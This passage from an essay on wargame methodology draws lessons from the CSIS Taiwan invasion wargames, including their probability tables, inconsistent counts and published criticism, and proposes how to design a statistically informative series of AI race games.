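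If the team played Ragnarok once, China won 2 of the 24 games, or about 8 per cent. That figure is useless as a forecast because it depends on how often the team played Ragnarok, which Cancian and colleagues designed to find out what China would need in order to win against American intervention. Ten more runs with the same result would have raised China's share to 35 per cent. The separate rows are far more useful. Readers who are confident that the United States would fight and that Japan would open its bases can concentrate on the first three rows, and those who doubt either can give the last two more weight.

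The team also used early games to decide which assumptions to vary. After several runs, they realised that a lot depended on whether the JASSM-ER, an American missile designed for targets on land, could also hit moving ships. The United States would have about 3,650 of these missiles in 2026, but only about 450 of the version built to attack ships. Public information didn't settle the question, so the base scenario gave the missile some ability to hit ships and the pessimistic ones gave it none. Assuming better-trained American pilots made little difference, because most of the American aircraft lost were on the ground. A simulated AI race probably also depends on a few assumptions this important, and one is likely to be how quickly a leader can turn RTAI into power over its rivals.

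Cancian and colleagues settled most combat with tables based on weapons data and past wars, so that results didn't depend on an umpire's opinion. They estimated, for example, that one interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping an incoming missile, which gives two interceptors a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3²). After allowing for other kinds of failure, their base rule was that about 7 per cent of supersonic missiles hit a ship. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 27 per cent had hit, so in some games they raised the figure to 25 per cent.

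Designers of AI race games can only partly copy this method. They have some data on how fast models improve and what computing costs, but no record of finished RTAI systems from which to estimate how often one is unsafe. They can only try several values for that rate and report how the endings change.

### Criticism of the Taiwan game

Cancian and colleagues themselves warn against treating the numbers from their games as statistical projections. One reason is that players mattered so much. In the pessimistic games, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and others held back. In another game, China lost its invasion fleet in the first turn because its player tried to defend the Chinese coast and invade Taiwan at the same time. Anyone who had seen only that game would have thought an invasion was hopeless. (A reader who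 knows Intelligence Rising only from the session that TIME described is in a similar position.)

The report's counts are also inconsistent. It gives the number of pessimistic games as both 19 and 18, and it lists 13 stalemates but divides them into groups of 3, 7 and 2, which sum to 12. With 19 pessimistic games, the total comes to at least 26. The main conclusions still hold, but calculating exact rates would require a list of the individual runs.

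The people who built the game also scored it. If the result was unclear when the outside players left, the project staff sometimes played a few more turns and then judged who was winning. Playing on usefully shows whether an early lead lasts, but outsiders should have done the scoring. The definitions of each outcome do leave less room for judgement than most. For example, a Chinese victory requires Chinese troops to outnumber Taiwanese troops on the island.

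In The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario*, Lyle Goldstein of the think tank Defense Priorities praised the team for publishing its methods and assumptions. But he called any such game a vast simplification and warned that China probably has weapons that outsiders don't know about. Repeating the game wouldn't correct that error, because every run would start with the same incomplete list of Chinese weapons. AI race games have the same problem, because they can leave out unreleased AI models that their designers don't know about.

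Heath (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, arguing that analysts should be wary of using combat games to study deterrence, escalation or alliances. Cancian and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fixing the big political decisions in advance, including whether the United States fights and whether Japan helps, and letting the players decide how to conduct the war. In an AI race game, players mostly make political decisions. A designer could fix some of them, for instance by starting half the games with a treaty in force, but fixing all of them would leave the players little to decide.

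Different designers also get very different results. Kitchen's *Red Dragon Rising* compared Taiwan wargames from 2016 to 2023 and found outcomes ranging from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. Cancian and colleagues note that classified American games reportedly go much better for China than theirs did. They suggest several reasons, including umpires who rely on personal judgement, games that stop after the first few days of fighting and designers who want to expose American weaknesses. Games about a technology that doesn't exist yet could easily vary more than games about ships and missiles. We can't tell from one team's games, however many it runs, how much of the result comes from the team.

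### A series that would be informative

A good series of AI race games would start with a few assumptions that the designers expect to matter, because they can't test every combination. Cancian and colleagues identified 25 uncertain factors, which gave about 33.5 million combinations with only two values each. Even five factors would give 32 combinations, and playing each ten times would take 320 games. It would be more practical to vary one or two factors at a time, beginning with the size of the leader's initial advantage.

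If the organisers ran 48 games of four and a half hours each, half with an even start and half with one side a year ahead, they would need 216 hours, slightly more than the Intelligence Rising team spent on its 43 games. If the true rates were as far apart as 10 and 70 per cent, 24 games of each kind would almost certainly reveal the difference. A smaller difference would take many more games to detect. For a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent, the organisers would need about 80 games of each kind, even if all the games were independent.

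Twelve facilitators should run four games each, two from each start. At the hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the 48 games would provide as much information about the overall rate as 30 independent games, compared with 12 if three facilitators ran 16 each. Giving every facilitator both starts would also prevent a pessimistic facilitator from making long leads look more dangerous than they are. Some of the twelve should come from outside the designers' professional circle and expect a different ending than the designers do. A second team could then repeat part of the series using its own rules.

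Before the first game, the organisers should publish a numbered list of planned runs, a definition of each ending and the rule for when play stops. Play should continue for a fixed period after someone reaches RTAI, perhaps a year of game time in short turns, so that the leader has to use its advantage while rivals can still respond. Two people who had no part in the design should then classify each ending from the full record, without knowing what the designers expected, and report how often they disagreed.

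The organisers should publish every run on the list, including abandoned ones. A short account of how each game reached its ending would also help. A wargame study of nuclear use, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), has a diagram of the many paths that games took to their outcomes, although the study didn't address how likely nuclear use was. A similar diagram for an AI race would show whether actors usually became dominant through an early lead, a theft or a lucky roll at the end. Forecasters could then discount the paths they found implausible.

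A think tank could carry out such a project. The team behind the Taiwan invasion game later ran 26 iterations of a game about a Chinese blockade of the island, according to CSIS's *Report Launch*.

The organisers could also test part of the series against reality without waiting for RTAI. If a game starts in the present and its first turn covers six months, the players' early moves are forecasts for those six months. The organisers could count how often, across the 48 games, a government takes a stake in an AI company, tightens its chip exports or signs an agreement on AI, and compare those rates with what happens. One six-month period would prove little, but a team that repeated this every six months for several years would learn how far it could treat its frequencies as probabilities. A bad record on early moves would be a strong reason to distrust the games' forecast of the ending, though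 a good record wouldn't guarantee that the forecast was good.
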